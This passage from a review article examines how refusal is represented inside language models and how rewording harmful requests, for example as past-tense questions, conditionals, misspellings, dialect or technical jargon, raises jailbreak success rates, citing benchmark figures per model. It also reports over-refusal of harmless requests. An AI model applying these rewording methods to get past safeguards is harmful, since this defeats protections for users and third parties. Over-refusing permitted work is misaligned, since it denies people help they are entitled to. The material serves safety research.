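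Directions that researchers choose themselves may mix several concepts. To look for simpler parts, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second neural network that learns to rebuild the first model's activations from a large set of *features*, with only a few switched on for any one input. That restriction makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal language. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) tests whether chosen features contribute to refusal by setting them to zero and rebuilding the activations without them. The features' labels are less certain than the measurements, because language models often write the labels from example texts and some features have no clear meaning.

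### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Doing this at different layers and tokens gave several candidate directions per model, and they kept the one that worked best in steering tests.

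Removing that direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". In a later paper, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. Harmless prompts that were refused also overlapped with answered prompts along this direction, so it did not explain those false refusals.

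Others have questioned whether the direction is unique. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cone-shaped regions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, impossible tasks and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

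In steering, though, the 11 directions acted much like a single control. Adding any of them to Gemma-2 9B made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, so it is more informative that both rates also rose together at lower strengths. The style of refusal did differ, with some directions leading the model to say that it wasn't human and others to say that the request was illegal. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style.

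Removing directions had less consistent results. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 81% of Gemma-2 9B's refusals, but removing a direction from any single kind ended no more than about 14%. Joad and colleagues write that safety refusals collapsed when they removed the main safety direction. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where removing it ended 1.8% of refusals on Gemma-2 and 14.1% on Llama 3, though different sets of prompts may explain the discrepancy. Their results support a large shared component of refusal, but not a single direction that covers every case.

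### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two in Llama-2 7B Chat, Llama-3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

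Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, with special tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. Researchers compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last token of the template. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the user's text resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at first and those for refused requests by the end of the template. When the researchers left out the template tokens after the message, Llama-3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

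They then computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another test to tell their effects apart. They described a harmless request and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed how the model assessed the request, and the refusal direction mainly made it more likely to decline.

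The harmfulness and refusal signals usually go together, as expected if harmfulness feeds into refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found separate features for each, with the harm features acting on refusal features later in the network. But many of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered still scored as harmful internally. Persuasive rewrites, which change a request's content, sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well.

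More recent studies find the same separation between detecting harm and refusing in other kinds of model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model. A signal for harm appeared in the middle layers in every language tested, while the change that accompanies refusal grew in the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers several times. With only one pass, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96% of its ability to detect harm but only 16% on the study's measure of refusal.

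Models may also differ in the information they use to decide whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3 7B's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Refusal depended on a narrow harm signal and little on the broader moral information that the model used when asked to judge right and wrong. Llama-3.1 8B's refusals did depend on the broader information, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear.

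### Which findings predict sensitivity to wording

Most of these findings are compatible with an effect of wording but do not predict one. A refusal direction or a small group of neurons could respond to harm equally well however the user phrased the request. Shallow alignment explains why a small change at the start of a reply can have large consequences, but gives no reason to expect that turning a command into a question would cause such a change. Klerings and colleagues found that a training method designed to make alignment deeper did not remove the effect of grammar, so shallowness is probably not the main cause.

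If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, a rewording can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This does not specify which rewordings would do so. Klerings and colleagues tested the idea with a probe trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests worded as commands. Its accuracy stayed at around 70% on the same kinds of request in seven other grammatical forms, while the attack success rate varied widely. That accuracy is only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance, and the harm signal may still have weakened on some of the requests that got harmful answers. The researchers also made Gemma-2 2B refuse more by strengthening a feature linked to imperative verbs, which is direct evidence that grammar affects refusal in that model.

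Spelling and word choice could instead weaken the harm signal itself. Zhao and colleagues note that the harm features found with sparse autoencoders often correspond to dangerous-sounding words in the prompt. If a model relies on such words, replacing them, or misspelling them so that they break into different tokens, could make the harm harder for it to detect. Liu and colleagues' method depends on something similar, since garbling key words shifted the logit gap in Qwen3-4B. A shift in the gap doesn't necessarily change the reply, but it shows that spelling affects the scores behind refusal. A probe could help distinguish the two routes, since the harm signal should fall if a rewording hides the harm and hold steady if it acts only on refusal.

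## Commands, questions, tenses and conditionals

### The past-tense study

Much of the interest in grammar began with *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested whether chatbots still refuse harmful requests worded as questions about the past. They took the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, a public collection covering ten kinds of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times. For example, the harmless command *Tell me how to get red wine out of cotton* would become *How did people get red wine out of cotton?* They sent the rewrites to eight models and counted an attack as successful if any of a request's 20 rewrites got a harmful answer. They then did the same with questions about the future.

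The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. GPT-4 judged the replies, except in the last column.

| Model | Direct request | Future | Past | Past, judged by Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 11 | 27 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 53 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 25 | 74 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 59 | 74 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 39 | 82 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 42 | 83 | 66 |
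| GPT-4o | 1 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 94 | 98 | 56 |

The past tense weakened refusal in all eight models, though the measured size of the effect depends heavily on which judge scored the responses. Allowing 20 tries per request also raised the success rates, but it explains only part of the increase, because a single past-tense rewrite worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o, compared with 1% for direct requests. Llama-3 8B was the most resistant model, possibly in part because it was the only one the researchers ran with a special safety instruction.

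On most models, nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm got through. Requests involving harassment, disinformation or sexual content got through less often, perhaps because they contain more words that show they are harmful. The method was also less effective for requests for a specific piece of writing, such as a poem.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought the models had seen too few past-tense requests in their refusal training. To check this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the fine-tuning data and measured false refusals on JBB-Behaviors' 100 harmless requests, which cover the same topics as the harmful ones.

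| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense requests that got a harmful answer (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

A few hundred examples closed the gap, but the smallest share of refusals in the training data that closed it also raised false refusals from 3% to 22%. The researchers didn't fine-tune a comparison model on refusals of direct requests, so some of the improvement may have come from teaching the model to refuse more of everything. The rise in false refusals suggests that this happened to some extent.

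### Later tests of the past tense

The published version of the study added o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Past-tense questions succeeded for 84% of requests on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the answers, and for 50% on both when Llama-3 70B did. Many of the answers were too general to be very useful, such as advice on how to write an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

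*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the test on four open-weight models, again with 20 rewrites per request. The ASR was 28% for OLMo-2 7B, 38% for Gemma-2 9B, 42% for Llama-3.1 8B and 51% for Qwen2.5 7B. In the original study, the ASR for Gemma-2 9B was 74% on the same collection of requests. The later study used GPT-4.1 as its judge instead of GPT-4, which may account for much of the difference.

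They also looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) involved when a past-tense request got through. Switching those heads off lowered the ASR by 4 to 13 points, while switching off random heads lowered it by about 1 or 2. The heads contribute to the effect, but most of it remained without them. Fine-tuning again led to refusals of harmless requests. When refusals made up 30% of the training data, Qwen2.5 7B's ASR fell from 51% to 0%, but its refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose from 12.9% to 98.5%.

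OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside its own models, using 60 prohibited questions in about 20 variations each. The two Claude models were most vulnerable to the past-tense variation. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more consistently. OpenAI based these comparisons on its own reading of the replies because its automatic grader made many mistakes, especially on the Claude models.

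### Eight grammatical forms

Changing a command into a question about the past changes both its tense and its *mood*. *HarmPot* (2024), a scheme for labelling social media posts, uses a standard definition of mood as the way grammar reflects a speaker's purpose, such as commanding, asking or stating. If the model stops refusing after this change, the question form could be responsible instead of the tense.

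Klerings and colleagues separated the two in *Mood Matters*. They started with the same 100 harmful requests and the 100 harmless ones that resemble them, all worded as commands, and used Llama-3.3 70B to rewrite each command in seven other forms. They tested 16 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families, and ran every version of every request ten times on each model.

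Conditionals had the highest ASR@10 on all 16 models. The increase over commands ranged from 15 points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 points on Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, and for Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek, the increase was greater in the larger model. Choosing the form with the highest ASR@10 out of seven can exaggerate the increase, but the same form would be unlikely to rank highest on all 16 models by chance.

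A reply counted as a success only if the guard model WildGuard labelled it both compliant and harmful. To check WildGuard, the researchers labelled 120 replies by hand and agreed with it on 91.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled a reply a refusal when the human labeller thought the model had complied, so the reported rates may be somewhat low. But 120 replies across 16 models and eight forms is fewer than one per combination, so the check can't show whether WildGuard makes more mistakes on some forms than on others.

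The researchers studied a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, in more detail. The table gives its results with one reply per request, along with harmless examples of each form, written for illustration.

| Form | Example | Harmful answers (of 100) | False refusals (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Tell me how to get red wine out of cotton. | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | I'd like to know how to get red wine out of cotton. | 2 | 30 |
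| Passive question | How is red wine removed from cotton? | 10 | 8 |
| Present-tense question | How do people get red wine out of cotton? | 11 | 16 |
| Future-tense question | How will people get red wine out of cotton? | 12 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | How did people get red wine out of cotton? | 17 | 17 |
| Nominalised (an action turned into a noun) | What does the removal of red wine from cotton involve? | 21 | 13 |
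| Conditional | If someone wanted to get red wine out of cotton, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 |

On this model, most of the effect of past-tense questions comes from the question form. Present-tense questions got 11 harmful answers and past-tense ones got 17, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Klerings and colleagues report that, across their wider tests, the past tense adds to the effect of asking a question.

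The gap between commands and conditionals is 24 points with greedy decoding and widens to 60 points when each request gets ten tries (ASR@10). Repetition alone can produce harmful answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent unchanged requests 100 times each and got at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the stricter of their two judging methods. But the commands in *Mood Matters* also got ten tries, so repetition can't have created the gap, although it can enlarge it.

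Gemma-2 2B gave more harmful answers to conditionals than to commands, but it also made fewer false refusals, 8 instead of 25 (last column of the table). It seems to refuse conditionals less often whether or not they are harmful. That is still a safety problem, but it is different from losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The model refused statements about as readily as commands, which doesn't fit the idea that only commands trigger refusal.

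### Whether the model still recognises harm

If a model answers a harmful conditional, it may have failed to notice the harm, or it may have noticed but not refused. Klerings and colleagues tried to find out which with a probe, using a method similar to that of Zhao and colleagues. For each layer, they averaged a model's activations over all the tokens in a prompt. They used 70% of the commands to compute one average for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, and then scored each new request by which average it was closer to:

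score = cos(request, harmful average) − cos(request, harmless average),

where cos is the cosine similarity. They averaged the scores over all layers and classified a request as harmful if the result was zero or more.

Klerings and colleagues tested the probe on the remaining 30% of requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy was around 70% in every form, including commands. They conclude that the models' internal representation of harm remains stable, so the failure must come from something else.

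Steady accuracy doesn't establish that, because accuracy combines harmful and harmless requests and can stay level while the probe misses more of the harmful ones. Gemma-2 2B's own replies show how this can happen. Suppose we treat the model as a classifier that labels a request harmless when it answers and harmful otherwise, and we count any reply to a harmful request as correct unless it is a harmful answer. The model gets 175 of the 200 commands right (100 harmful and 75 harmless) and 168 of the 200 conditionals (76 harmful and 92 harmless). Accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 84%, even though harmful answers rise from 0 to 24.

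A probe could shift in the same way. To rule this out, researchers would need to know the probe's accuracy on the harmful requests alone, especially those the model answered.

It's also unclear what the probe detects. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful prompts learn instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness, and that simple methods based on short word sequences do about as well. Changing a command into a conditional usually leaves the dangerous words in place, so a probe that relied on those words would be equally accurate on both forms, however the model itself interpreted the request. The harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors cover the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes them harder to tell apart by their words and may be why the accuracy is only 70%.

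The probe provides some evidence against the simplest alternative, that models can't recognise harm at all outside commands. If that were true, the probe's accuracy should have fallen to about 50% on the other forms. But the harm signal could still be weaker in conditionals.

### Steering the "imperative" feature

The next experiment tested whether grammar has a causal effect on refusal. Klerings and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search the first five layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that were more active on commands than on conditionals and that, when strengthened, increased activity along the model's refusal direction. They compared commands with conditionals in ordinary text, including television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions, so that harmful topics wouldn't influence the comparison.

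The researchers focused on a feature in layer 5 whose automatic label describes imperative verbs and command-related expressions. The model had given 97 harmful answers to requests in the seven other forms. When they strengthened the feature, all 97 became refusals. Strengthening three randomly chosen features at the same setting turned an average of 18% into refusals, so disturbing the model causes some refusals by itself, but far fewer.

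Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse 49–66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on their form. Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate", meaning that it depends on both command-like grammar and apparent harm. In support, they found that Qwen-2.5 7B, Apertus 8B and Gemma-2 9B refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands that didn't look harmful, compared with 10–35% of the harmless commands in JBB-Behaviors.

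The reverse test had a weaker effect. Suppressing the feature ended the refusal of harmful commands in 23% of cases but produced harmful answers in only 8%, compared with 24% when the commands were rewritten as conditionals. Because suppression did less than rewriting, the feature probably accounts for only part of the effect of grammar, although suppressing a feature only crudely imitates a change in grammar.

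The perfect score for strengthening the feature is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected features that would raise the refusal signal and then chose the strength that raised it most. This made an increase in refusals likely. They did not select the random features this way. A fairer control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but have nothing to do with grammar. If those also turned every answer into a refusal, the experiment would provide little evidence about commands in particular.

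Other features in the same search make this interpretation less certain. Two that respond to "how to" phrases turned 91% and 96% of harmful answers into refusals. "How to" can appear in questions and statements as well as commands, so the model may be reacting to signs that someone wants instructions rather than to imperative grammar. Strengthening similar features in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals. Those features' labels also refer to instructions or guidance rather than imperative verbs.

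The experiments by Klerings and colleagues support the claim that a feature associated with commands or instructions contributes to refusal in these three models. In their conclusion, they go further and suggest that syntax is necessary but not sufficient for refusal. But command grammar can't be strictly necessary, because Gemma-2 2B gave no harmful answer to 76 of the 100 conditionals.

### Commands in the training data

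To explain where the effect comes from, Klerings and colleagues examined the post-training data for Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. It was a command in 59–87% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training, and 96–97% of the sentences were in the active voice. The classifier was very accurate on their own rewrites.

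A model doesn't learn to refuse commands just because many of the requests it is trained on are commands. If commands make up 80% of the requests it learns to refuse and 80% of those it learns to answer, whether a request is a command can't help it learn when to refuse. The model would link commands with refusal only if they were more common among the refused requests than among the answered ones.

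The researchers found that the safety prompts for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 were more evenly balanced between commands and questions than the data as a whole. If anything, a command should then be a slight sign that the model ought to answer. Klerings and colleagues argue that the many commands in the rest of the data outweigh the balance in the safety prompts, but they don't explain why that would make models refuse commands more often. The audit also didn't count conditionals or nominalised requests. Both could be rare among the safety prompts even if questions are common, which would fit the finding that these two forms had the highest ASRs on Gemma-2 2B.

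The retraining experiment is more direct. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1 8B three times on a tenth of Tulu-3's fine-tuning data. The data for one version had no safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data, and they were all commands in one version and a mixture of grammatical forms in the other. The table shows each version's ASR@10 as a percentage.

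| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalised | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

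Safety examples worded as commands eliminated harmful answers to commands, but only reduced harmful answers to conditionals from 90% to 85%. When the same examples were worded in a mix of forms, harmful answers to conditionals fell to 8%. This is the study's best evidence that the grammar of safety examples matters. The two versions scored similarly on four tests of general ability.

Even with no safety examples (first column), the model gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and only 38% of commands. The grammar of the safety examples can't have caused this 52-point gap, although training on safety examples written only as commands widened it to 85 points. The original gap may come from pretraining or the rest of the fine-tuning data, or the conditionals may be easier to answer, for example because they ask for an explanation where the command asked for a finished piece of writing.

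Mixed training also made the model worse on commands, where ASR@10 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers suggest that this happened because the model was trained on fewer refusals of commands, and because the ordinary training data, still mostly commands, taught it to follow them. They think a larger training set might weaken the effect. Commands were the worst case after mixed training, so the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 23%. The paper's introduction says it fell from 85% to 8%, but both of those figures are for conditionals.

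Two further limits make the improvement hard to generalise. Llama-3.3 70B wrote both the mixed safety examples and the test requests, using the same instructions, so the retrained model may have learned Llama's way of phrasing a conditional. The general-ability tests also don't measure false refusals, and given the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5 7B, it would be useful to know whether the retrained model refused more harmless requests.

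Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 already showed a gap between grammatical forms after supervised fine-tuning, an early stage of post-training. Later stages widened the gap for some forms and narrowed it for others.

Klerings and colleagues tested two existing defences, and neither solved the problem. The method they call deep alignment trains a model to return to a refusal after it has begun a harmful answer. On Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points. Circuit breakers, which they tested in a Llama model and a Mistral model, are a training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it starts to process something harmful. Harmful commands reliably set off the circuit breakers, while other forms mostly got ordinary refusals. Those refusals still protect the user, but they suggest that the model processes the forms differently. The circuit-breaker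 models also refused more of the harmless requests.

### Does a rewritten request ask for the same thing?

All of these results are evidence about wording only if the rewrites ask for the same thing as the originals. Grammar alone can't show whether they do. *HarmPot* describes *indirect speech acts*, in which a sentence's form doesn't match its purpose. For example, a guest who says *If someone could pass the salt, that would be lovely* is asking for the salt. *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to voice assistants in 51 languages, also notes that an English conditional can express a wish that works much like a command. A conditional can therefore make the same request as a command, and usually does for a simple "how to" question.

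For other requests, the rewrite changes what the user is asking for. *Write a leaflet about getting red wine out of cotton* asks for a leaflet. *How did people get red wine out of cotton?* asks for an explanation, and so does *How would someone write a leaflet about it?* If the leaflet itself were harmful, a model could reasonably refuse the first request and answer the others. This may be why it was hard to get poems in the past-tense study. JBB-Behaviors includes many requests to write something, so the problem could affect a good share of the results.

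Klerings and colleagues inspected samples of their rewrites to check that the grammar was correct and matched the intended form. They told Llama-3.3 70B to keep the meaning the same but don't report how often it did. Zhou and colleagues measured how often their rewrites kept the original intent, and found that indirect and hypothetical questions lost it more often than the other rewrites did.

Past-tense requests are also hard to judge, because people have good reasons to ask about history. In one of OpenAI's examples, both Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past. They listed discriminatory laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, and added that knowing this history helps people recognise such tactics. OpenAI presents these replies as failures, but much of the same material is in school history books, and it would be little help to someone with bad intentions.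 In another example, OpenAI's o4-mini gave a detailed account of how restaurant owners had faked records for health inspectors, and a dishonest owner could easily use it now.

A judge that checks only for harmful content in the reply can't always separate these cases. Researchers would learn more by also checking whether the reply fulfills the original command. o1's answers to past-tense requests were not very specific, which suggests that this extra check could lower some of the reported rates considerably.

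### How far the results extend

*Mood Matters* tested only English, and languages express commands in different ways. Of the 51 languages in *MASSIVE*, 33 mark a command with the form of the verb, often with a suffix. Another ten have no special verb form and rely on cues such as word order or vocabulary. We can't tell from English results whether a model would pick up on a verb ending more easily than on word order, or would respond to the purpose of the sentence in any language.

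The models also have at most 70 billion parameters, and they reply without the long reasoning that many newer models do first. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a reasoning model can settle on a refusal at any point in its reasoning, so earlier findings about how refusal works don't apply directly. The reasoning might help a model identify a conditional as a request. It might also lead the model to justify answering, as o1 sometimes did when it recognised that a request could be harmful but treated it as history.

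For commercial models and DeepSeek-V3, Zhou and colleagues' results are in the opposite direction to those in *Mood Matters*. Zhou and colleagues compared direct requests with indirect or hypothetical questions, the closest of their rewrites to a conditional. The table shows the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer and, in brackets, the percentage that the model refused.

| Model | Direct request | Indirect or hypothetical question |
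|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 (89.2) | 8.4 (85.4) |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 (90.8) | 6.2 (87.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 (80.0) | 10.8 (70.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 (71.4) | 7.3 (61.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 (77.3) | 6.8 (85.7) |

None of the five models became clearly less safe, and DeepSeek-V3 became significantly safer. The refusal rate fell on four of them, as it would if grammar affected refusal, but harmful answers also fell on the two Gemini models. Some of the rewrites softened the request, so the models may have been right to answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried each request only once, at temperature 0, and cut replies off at 256 tokens, so they would miss some harmful answers that ten tries with longer replies might reveal.

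Those differences make it hard to say whether the commercial models resist conditionals better or whether the test was easier for them. Newer models seem harder to fool in general. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 ways of getting around refusal on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates tended to fall with each newer model. But GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of past-tense questions on a single try in one study and to 6.2% of indirect questions in another. The two studies used different requests, judges and rewrites, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from grammar. A direct comparison would require checking the eight forms from *Mood Matters* for meaning and sending them to current commercial models, with the same number of tries for each.

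## Misspellings, broken grammar, slang and dialect

### The run-on-sentence claim

The eight grammatical forms in *Mood Matters* were all correct English. In August 2025, several news outlets reported that incorrect English gets past safeguards. The Register, in a passage reposted in Slashdot's *One Long Sentence is All It Takes To Make LLMs Misbehave*, said that a prompt only had to use "terrible grammar" and be "one massive run-on sentence". heise's *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely* attributed the bypass to missing full stops and commas as well as mistakes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research discovers a method to circumvent AI censorship* repeated the claim, relying on The Register.

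All three outlets credited Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks. The claim seems to come from a rule of thumb in the group's paper. A jmason.ie post with the same title as Slashdot's (2025) quotes the rule, which is about where the full stop falls in an attack. The quoted passage doesn't mention grammatical mistakes, and a very long sentence needn't contain any.

Unit 42's own summary of *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) doesn't mention grammar, punctuation or run-on sentences. *Logit-Gap Steering* compares models with and without post-training on identically worded prompts, and reports that the training widened the logit gap in favour of refusal on at least 97.5% of AdvBench's 520 prompts in each of three model families. It is unconfirmed whether the paper also compared grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same request. Neither heise nor the reposted passage from The Register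 cites such a comparison, so their reports aren't evidence that bad grammar has an effect of its own.

heise also offers an explanation, which is that without punctuation the model reads the entire prompt before its safeguards can react. But a chatbot always processes the entire prompt before it produces the first token of its reply, however the user punctuates it. A full stop in the middle doesn't give the model an earlier chance to refuse. Missing punctuation could still affect the model's internal activity in some other way, but showing that would take an experiment.

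### How a misspelling changes what the model reads

The software that cuts text into tokens has a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as *laundry* probably has its own entry. The misspelling *luandry* almost certainly doesn't, so the software builds it from shorter entries, which vary between models but might be *lu*, *and* and *ry*. The model would then receive three tokens, one of which also spells the word "and", for what a person sees as one word with two letters swapped.

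The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token. The list for *laundry* reflects how people use the word, for example that it often appears near "detergent". The lists for the fragments don't, so the model has to work out the intended word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence. That is easy in *Which detergent should I use for my luandry?* but harder in a message with an error in every word. Some typing errors don't break a word into fragments but replace it with another common word, as when autocorrect changes *stain* to *strain*.

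A misspelling could weaken refusal by disguising the dangerous-sounding words that a model's harm features often respond to. But those words often also identify the topic of the request, so a model that can't recognize them probably can't help much either.

Both effects feed into the rate of harmful answers:

harmful answers = share of requests understood × share of those not refused.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model understands every correctly spelt request and refuses 80% of the harmful ones, so 20% get a harmful answer. When harmful requests are misspelt, it refuses only 70% of those it understands. If it understands 95% of the misspelt requests, 28.5% get a harmful answer. If it understands only 60%, 18% do, which is fewer than with correct spelling. The model then looks safer even though it refuses a smaller share of the requests it understands.

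Models can comply much less often when they can't understand a request, as results for codes such as Morse show. Xie and colleagues found that most models couldn't read requests in these codes and replied with nonsense, which counted as refusal. Compliance fell by at least 14 points in seven of the eight models tested. GPT-4o, which could read some of the codes, complied more often when requests were written in two of the four.

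Ordinary typing errors are much easier to read, especially for larger models. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to 1 to 16 tokens of each question and measured how often models answered correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of typos increased, but it fell less for larger models. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly without typos, so its accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

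That experiment didn't measure refusals, so it covers only the first half of the formula. If larger models understand more misspelt requests, they will give more harmful answers unless they also refuse more of the harmful requests. Wei and colleagues raised the same concern about mismatched generalisation.

### Misspellings, slang and dialect in SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench, from 2024, allows a direct comparison of these styles. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on its 440 original requests, all worded as commands, but tested only eight on the 20 rewrites of each request, to limit computation. The table shows the percentage of original requests each model complied with, followed by the change in percentage points for five of the rewrites.

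| Model | Original command | Misspellings | Slang | Uncommon dialect | Question | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +5 | +12 | +14 | +2 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 0 | +3 | +6 | −1 | +15 |
| Llama-3 8B | 22 | +8 | +5 | +3 | +2 | +10 |
| Llama-3 70B | 35 | +1 | +9 | +10 | −1 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +12 | −4 | −4 | −1 | +17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −8 | +13 |
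| Mistral 7B | 67 | +2 | −11 | 0 | −13 | +16 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +1 | 0 | +12 | −11 | +8 |

Averaged over the eight models, compliance rose by about 3 points for misspellings, 1 point for slang and 5 points for dialect. Many of the individual changes could be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only one reply per request, at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests per version, a change has to reach roughly five or six points before chance is unlikely to explain it. That estimate treats the versions as separate sets of requests. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the result for each request, not just the totals.

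Misspellings pass that mark on only two models, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B. Dialect clearly passes it on GPT-4o, Llama-3 70B and OpenChat 3.5. Slang made GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B more compliant but Mistral 7B less so. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, since misspellings affected the smaller Llama model more and dialect affected the larger one more.

The error claim therefore holds for some models and some kinds of non-standard language, but not in general. Technical terms had the most consistent effect in the table, raising compliance on all eight models by an average of 13.5 points. This fits poorly with the idea that bad English defeats safeguards, although technical vocabulary can also make a request more specific and so change its content. Researchers in Italy also weakened refusals in 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse, according to The Indian Express.

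Phrasing requests as questions mostly lowered compliance, with drops of 8 to 13 points on Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat. Klerings and colleagues found the opposite when they varied grammatical mood, but they tested other models and gave each request ten tries.

Some of SORRY-Bench's 44 topics are ones that developers deliberately allow, so compliance isn't always a safety failure. Most of the 56 models gave legal advice, for example, and GPT-4o usually answered requests for advice on adult topics, which OpenAI's published rules permitted. A rise in compliance on those topics is less worrying than a rise on fraud or violence, but the table doesn't separate them. Xie and colleagues also didn't apply the rewrites to harmless requests, so it's unclear whether GPT-4o became worse at recognising harm in dialect or just refused less of everything.

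The labels at least suit this comparison better than those in many studies. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 replies by hand, half of them to rewritten requests, and used some of these labels to train the judge model. The judge agreed well with the labels held back for testing, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. That figure combines original and rewritten requests, so the judge could still be less accurate on replies to dialect or slang.

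### Newer models and natural errors

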